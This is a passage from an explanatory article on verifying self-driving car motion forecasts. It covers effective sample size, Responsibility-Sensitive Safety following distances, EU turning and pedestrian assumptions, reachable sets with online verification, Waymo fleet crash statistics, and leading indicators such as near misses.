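Statisticians allow for this with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent forecasts that would provide as much information. If forecasts come in groups of m, and misses within a group have a correlation of r, it is the total number divided by

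1 + (m − 1) · r.

Suppose each hour of driving is a group of 450 forecasts and r is 0.1. If misses are rare, then after one miss, any other forecast in the same hour has about a 10% chance of missing too. The divisor is about 46, so three million forecasts are equivalent to about 65,000 independent ones. With no misses, they would show a miss rate below about 1 in 22,000 instead of 1 in a million. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take about 300,000 hours of driving with no misses.

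More driving doesn't help with situations that never occur during the drives. Hours driven before a software update may also no longer count as evidence, as Cruise's bus collision showed.

A region that misses only once in a million forecasts would also be large. If errors in each of the two directions followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the region's radius would be 5.3σ, compared with 2.45σ for a 95% region. Motion forecasts tend to have more very large errors than a bell curve predicts, so the region would probably have to be larger still.

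### Limits on what others can do

A planner can avoid relying on such small probabilities by assuming limits on how others will behave and staying safe as long as they keep within those limits. The best-known method for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS sets minimum distances and specifies what the car must do when a distance becomes too short.

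To follow another car, RSS assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The self-driving car keeps accelerating until it reacts, then brakes only moderately. The minimum distance is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

where v is the self-driving car's speed, ρ its reaction time, a its acceleration while reacting and b its braking rate. The speed of the car ahead is w, and its hardest braking is B. The first two terms are the distance covered before reacting, the third is the self-driving car's braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

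If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ at 0.5 s, a at 3 m/s², b at 4 m/s² and B at 8 m/s², then

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43 m.

The self-driving car can measure both speeds and doesn't need a learned forecast of whether the driver ahead will brake. Overconfident networks and disagreement that shrinks over a rollout therefore don't affect this distance. But the distance depends heavily on the assumed values.

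| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The self-driving car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| The car ahead brakes at no more than 4 m/s² | 18 m |
| The self-driving car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 62 m |
| The car ahead hits something and stops at once | 68 m |

In the last case, a car that kept the required 43 m could still crash, because an instant stop exceeds the assumed limit. Measurement errors matter too, since overestimating the speed of the car ahead by 1 m/s makes the calculated distance 2.6 m too short.

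The EU's rule for turning across traffic is similar. It assumes that an oncoming driver reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 3 m/s². At 40 mph, such a driver needs about 80 m to stop, a distance the car would cover in 4.5 s without braking. Under this rule, Cruise's car in 2022 would have had to wait if the speeding car was closer than that, whether the speeding car seemed about to turn or go straight.

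Both kinds of objection to this approach came up while the EU was drafting its regulation. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a technology industry association, argued that fixed limits on the time to collision can be excessive. The European Transport Safety Council's *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)*, also signed by groups representing cyclists and pedestrians, objected that the assumed speeds of pedestrians and cyclists were unrealistically low. The final regulation requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid visible pedestrians crossing at up to 5 km/h and cyclists crossing at up to 15 km/h. Someone running at 12 km/h covers 10 m in 3 s, compared with 4.2 m for a pedestrian at 5 km/h.

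*Reachable sets* extend the method from following distances to motion in general. A reachable set contains every position that a road user could reach by a given time without exceeding the assumed limits. The example below shows the set along the lane for a car that is traveling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and reach a top speed of 30 m/s.

| Time ahead | Shortest distance traveled | Longest distance traveled | Length of the set |
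|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 16 m | 21.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 2 s | 24 m | 46 m | 22 m |
| 4 s | 25 m | 103 m | 78 m |
| 8 s | 25 m | 223 m | 198 m |

At 8 s, the set covers almost 200 m of lane, and a planner that avoided it would rarely be able to merge. Over 5 s, the learned 95% regions that Chugh and Dorn calibrated for highway traffic averaged 2.1 to 2.6 m across. The set is much larger because it covers every permitted maneuver, however unlikely.

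Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) described a way around this in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. The car follows a plan based on ordinary forecasts, but only while it also has an emergency maneuver that avoids other road users' reachable sets and ends in a safe stop. If it can't find a new emergency maneuver for the next part of the plan, it carries out the last one it found. The worst-case limits then need to cover only the time until the car has stopped. A wrong forecast may cause an unnecessary stop, but not a collision, as long as the limits hold and the sensors detect every road user.

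This is probably the most useful role for a learned forecast whose small probabilities nobody can verify. The limits also need evidence, but that evidence is easier to collect. To show that fewer than one emergency stop in 1,000 exceeds 8 m/s², an engineer needs about 3,000 independent stops with none above it. Unlike the result of a coverage test, this result remains valid after a software update, because it describes how people brake rather than what a network predicts. The EU regulation calls for this kind of checking when a manufacturer departs from the listed values. The manufacturer must document its own assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in use.

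Worst-case limits don't remove the danger of braking too readily. At 20 m/s, 43 m is a gap of 2.2 s, and on a busy road other drivers will move into it, forcing the self-driving car to slow down each time to restore the distance. Hard braking for unlikely dangers contributed to the rear-end collisions behind the Zoox and Cruise braking recalls. RSS addresses this mainly by making the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance too. That may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't protect a motorcyclist who follows too closely.

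### Crash records from whole fleets

A fleet's crash record shows whether the complete system is safe in practice, without relying on any of these assumptions. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

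Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If human drivers had three injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 810 over this distance, and 82% fewer would be about 146. Random variation in a count of 146 is around 12 crashes either way. Unfair comparison is a bigger concern than chance, because human crashes often go unreported and the two groups must have driven on similar roads. The UN benchmark of a competent and careful driver is also stricter than the human average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers.

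Deaths are too rare to give the same confidence. Kalra and Paddock (*Driving to Safety*, 2016) calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it kills no more people per mile than US drivers do. Showing in this way that a fleet meets the EU's suggested target would take about 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 20 mph, 270 million miles takes 13.5 million hours, so even driving that distance without a death wouldn't be enough.

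A low crash rate is good evidence that the forecasts were adequate for how Waymo's cars drove, but it doesn't show that they were calibrated. A cautious planner, good brakes and alert drivers nearby can all make up for poor forecasts. If the company made its planner more assertive, the same forecasts might lead to more crashes. An average over 270 million miles also doesn't show that the cars can handle a situation they met only a few times. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its whole fleet over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, despite its low rate of injury crashes.

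Coverage tests can reveal before anyone is hurt that a forecast's regions are too small at junctions, and they help engineers find the fault. But they can't show how often movement outside those regions would lead to a crash.

Regulators are looking for *leading indicators*, which record events such as near misses before they become crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes a European Commission paper on them from October 2026. Researchers tested simple indicators on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and the time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. An AUC measures only how well an indicator ranks crashes above normal driving, so it can't be used to estimate how many crashes to expect from a given number of close calls.

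Forecast misses could serve as an indicator. Eight seconds after each forecast, the car usually knows where the other vehicle went, so a fleet can count misses without waiting for a crash. The most informative count would include only misses in which the other vehicle entered space that the car had planned to use. In the invented chain above, each car would record one such miss about every 220 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would record about 4.5 an hour. At that rate, a company could notice within days if a software update had made these misses more common.
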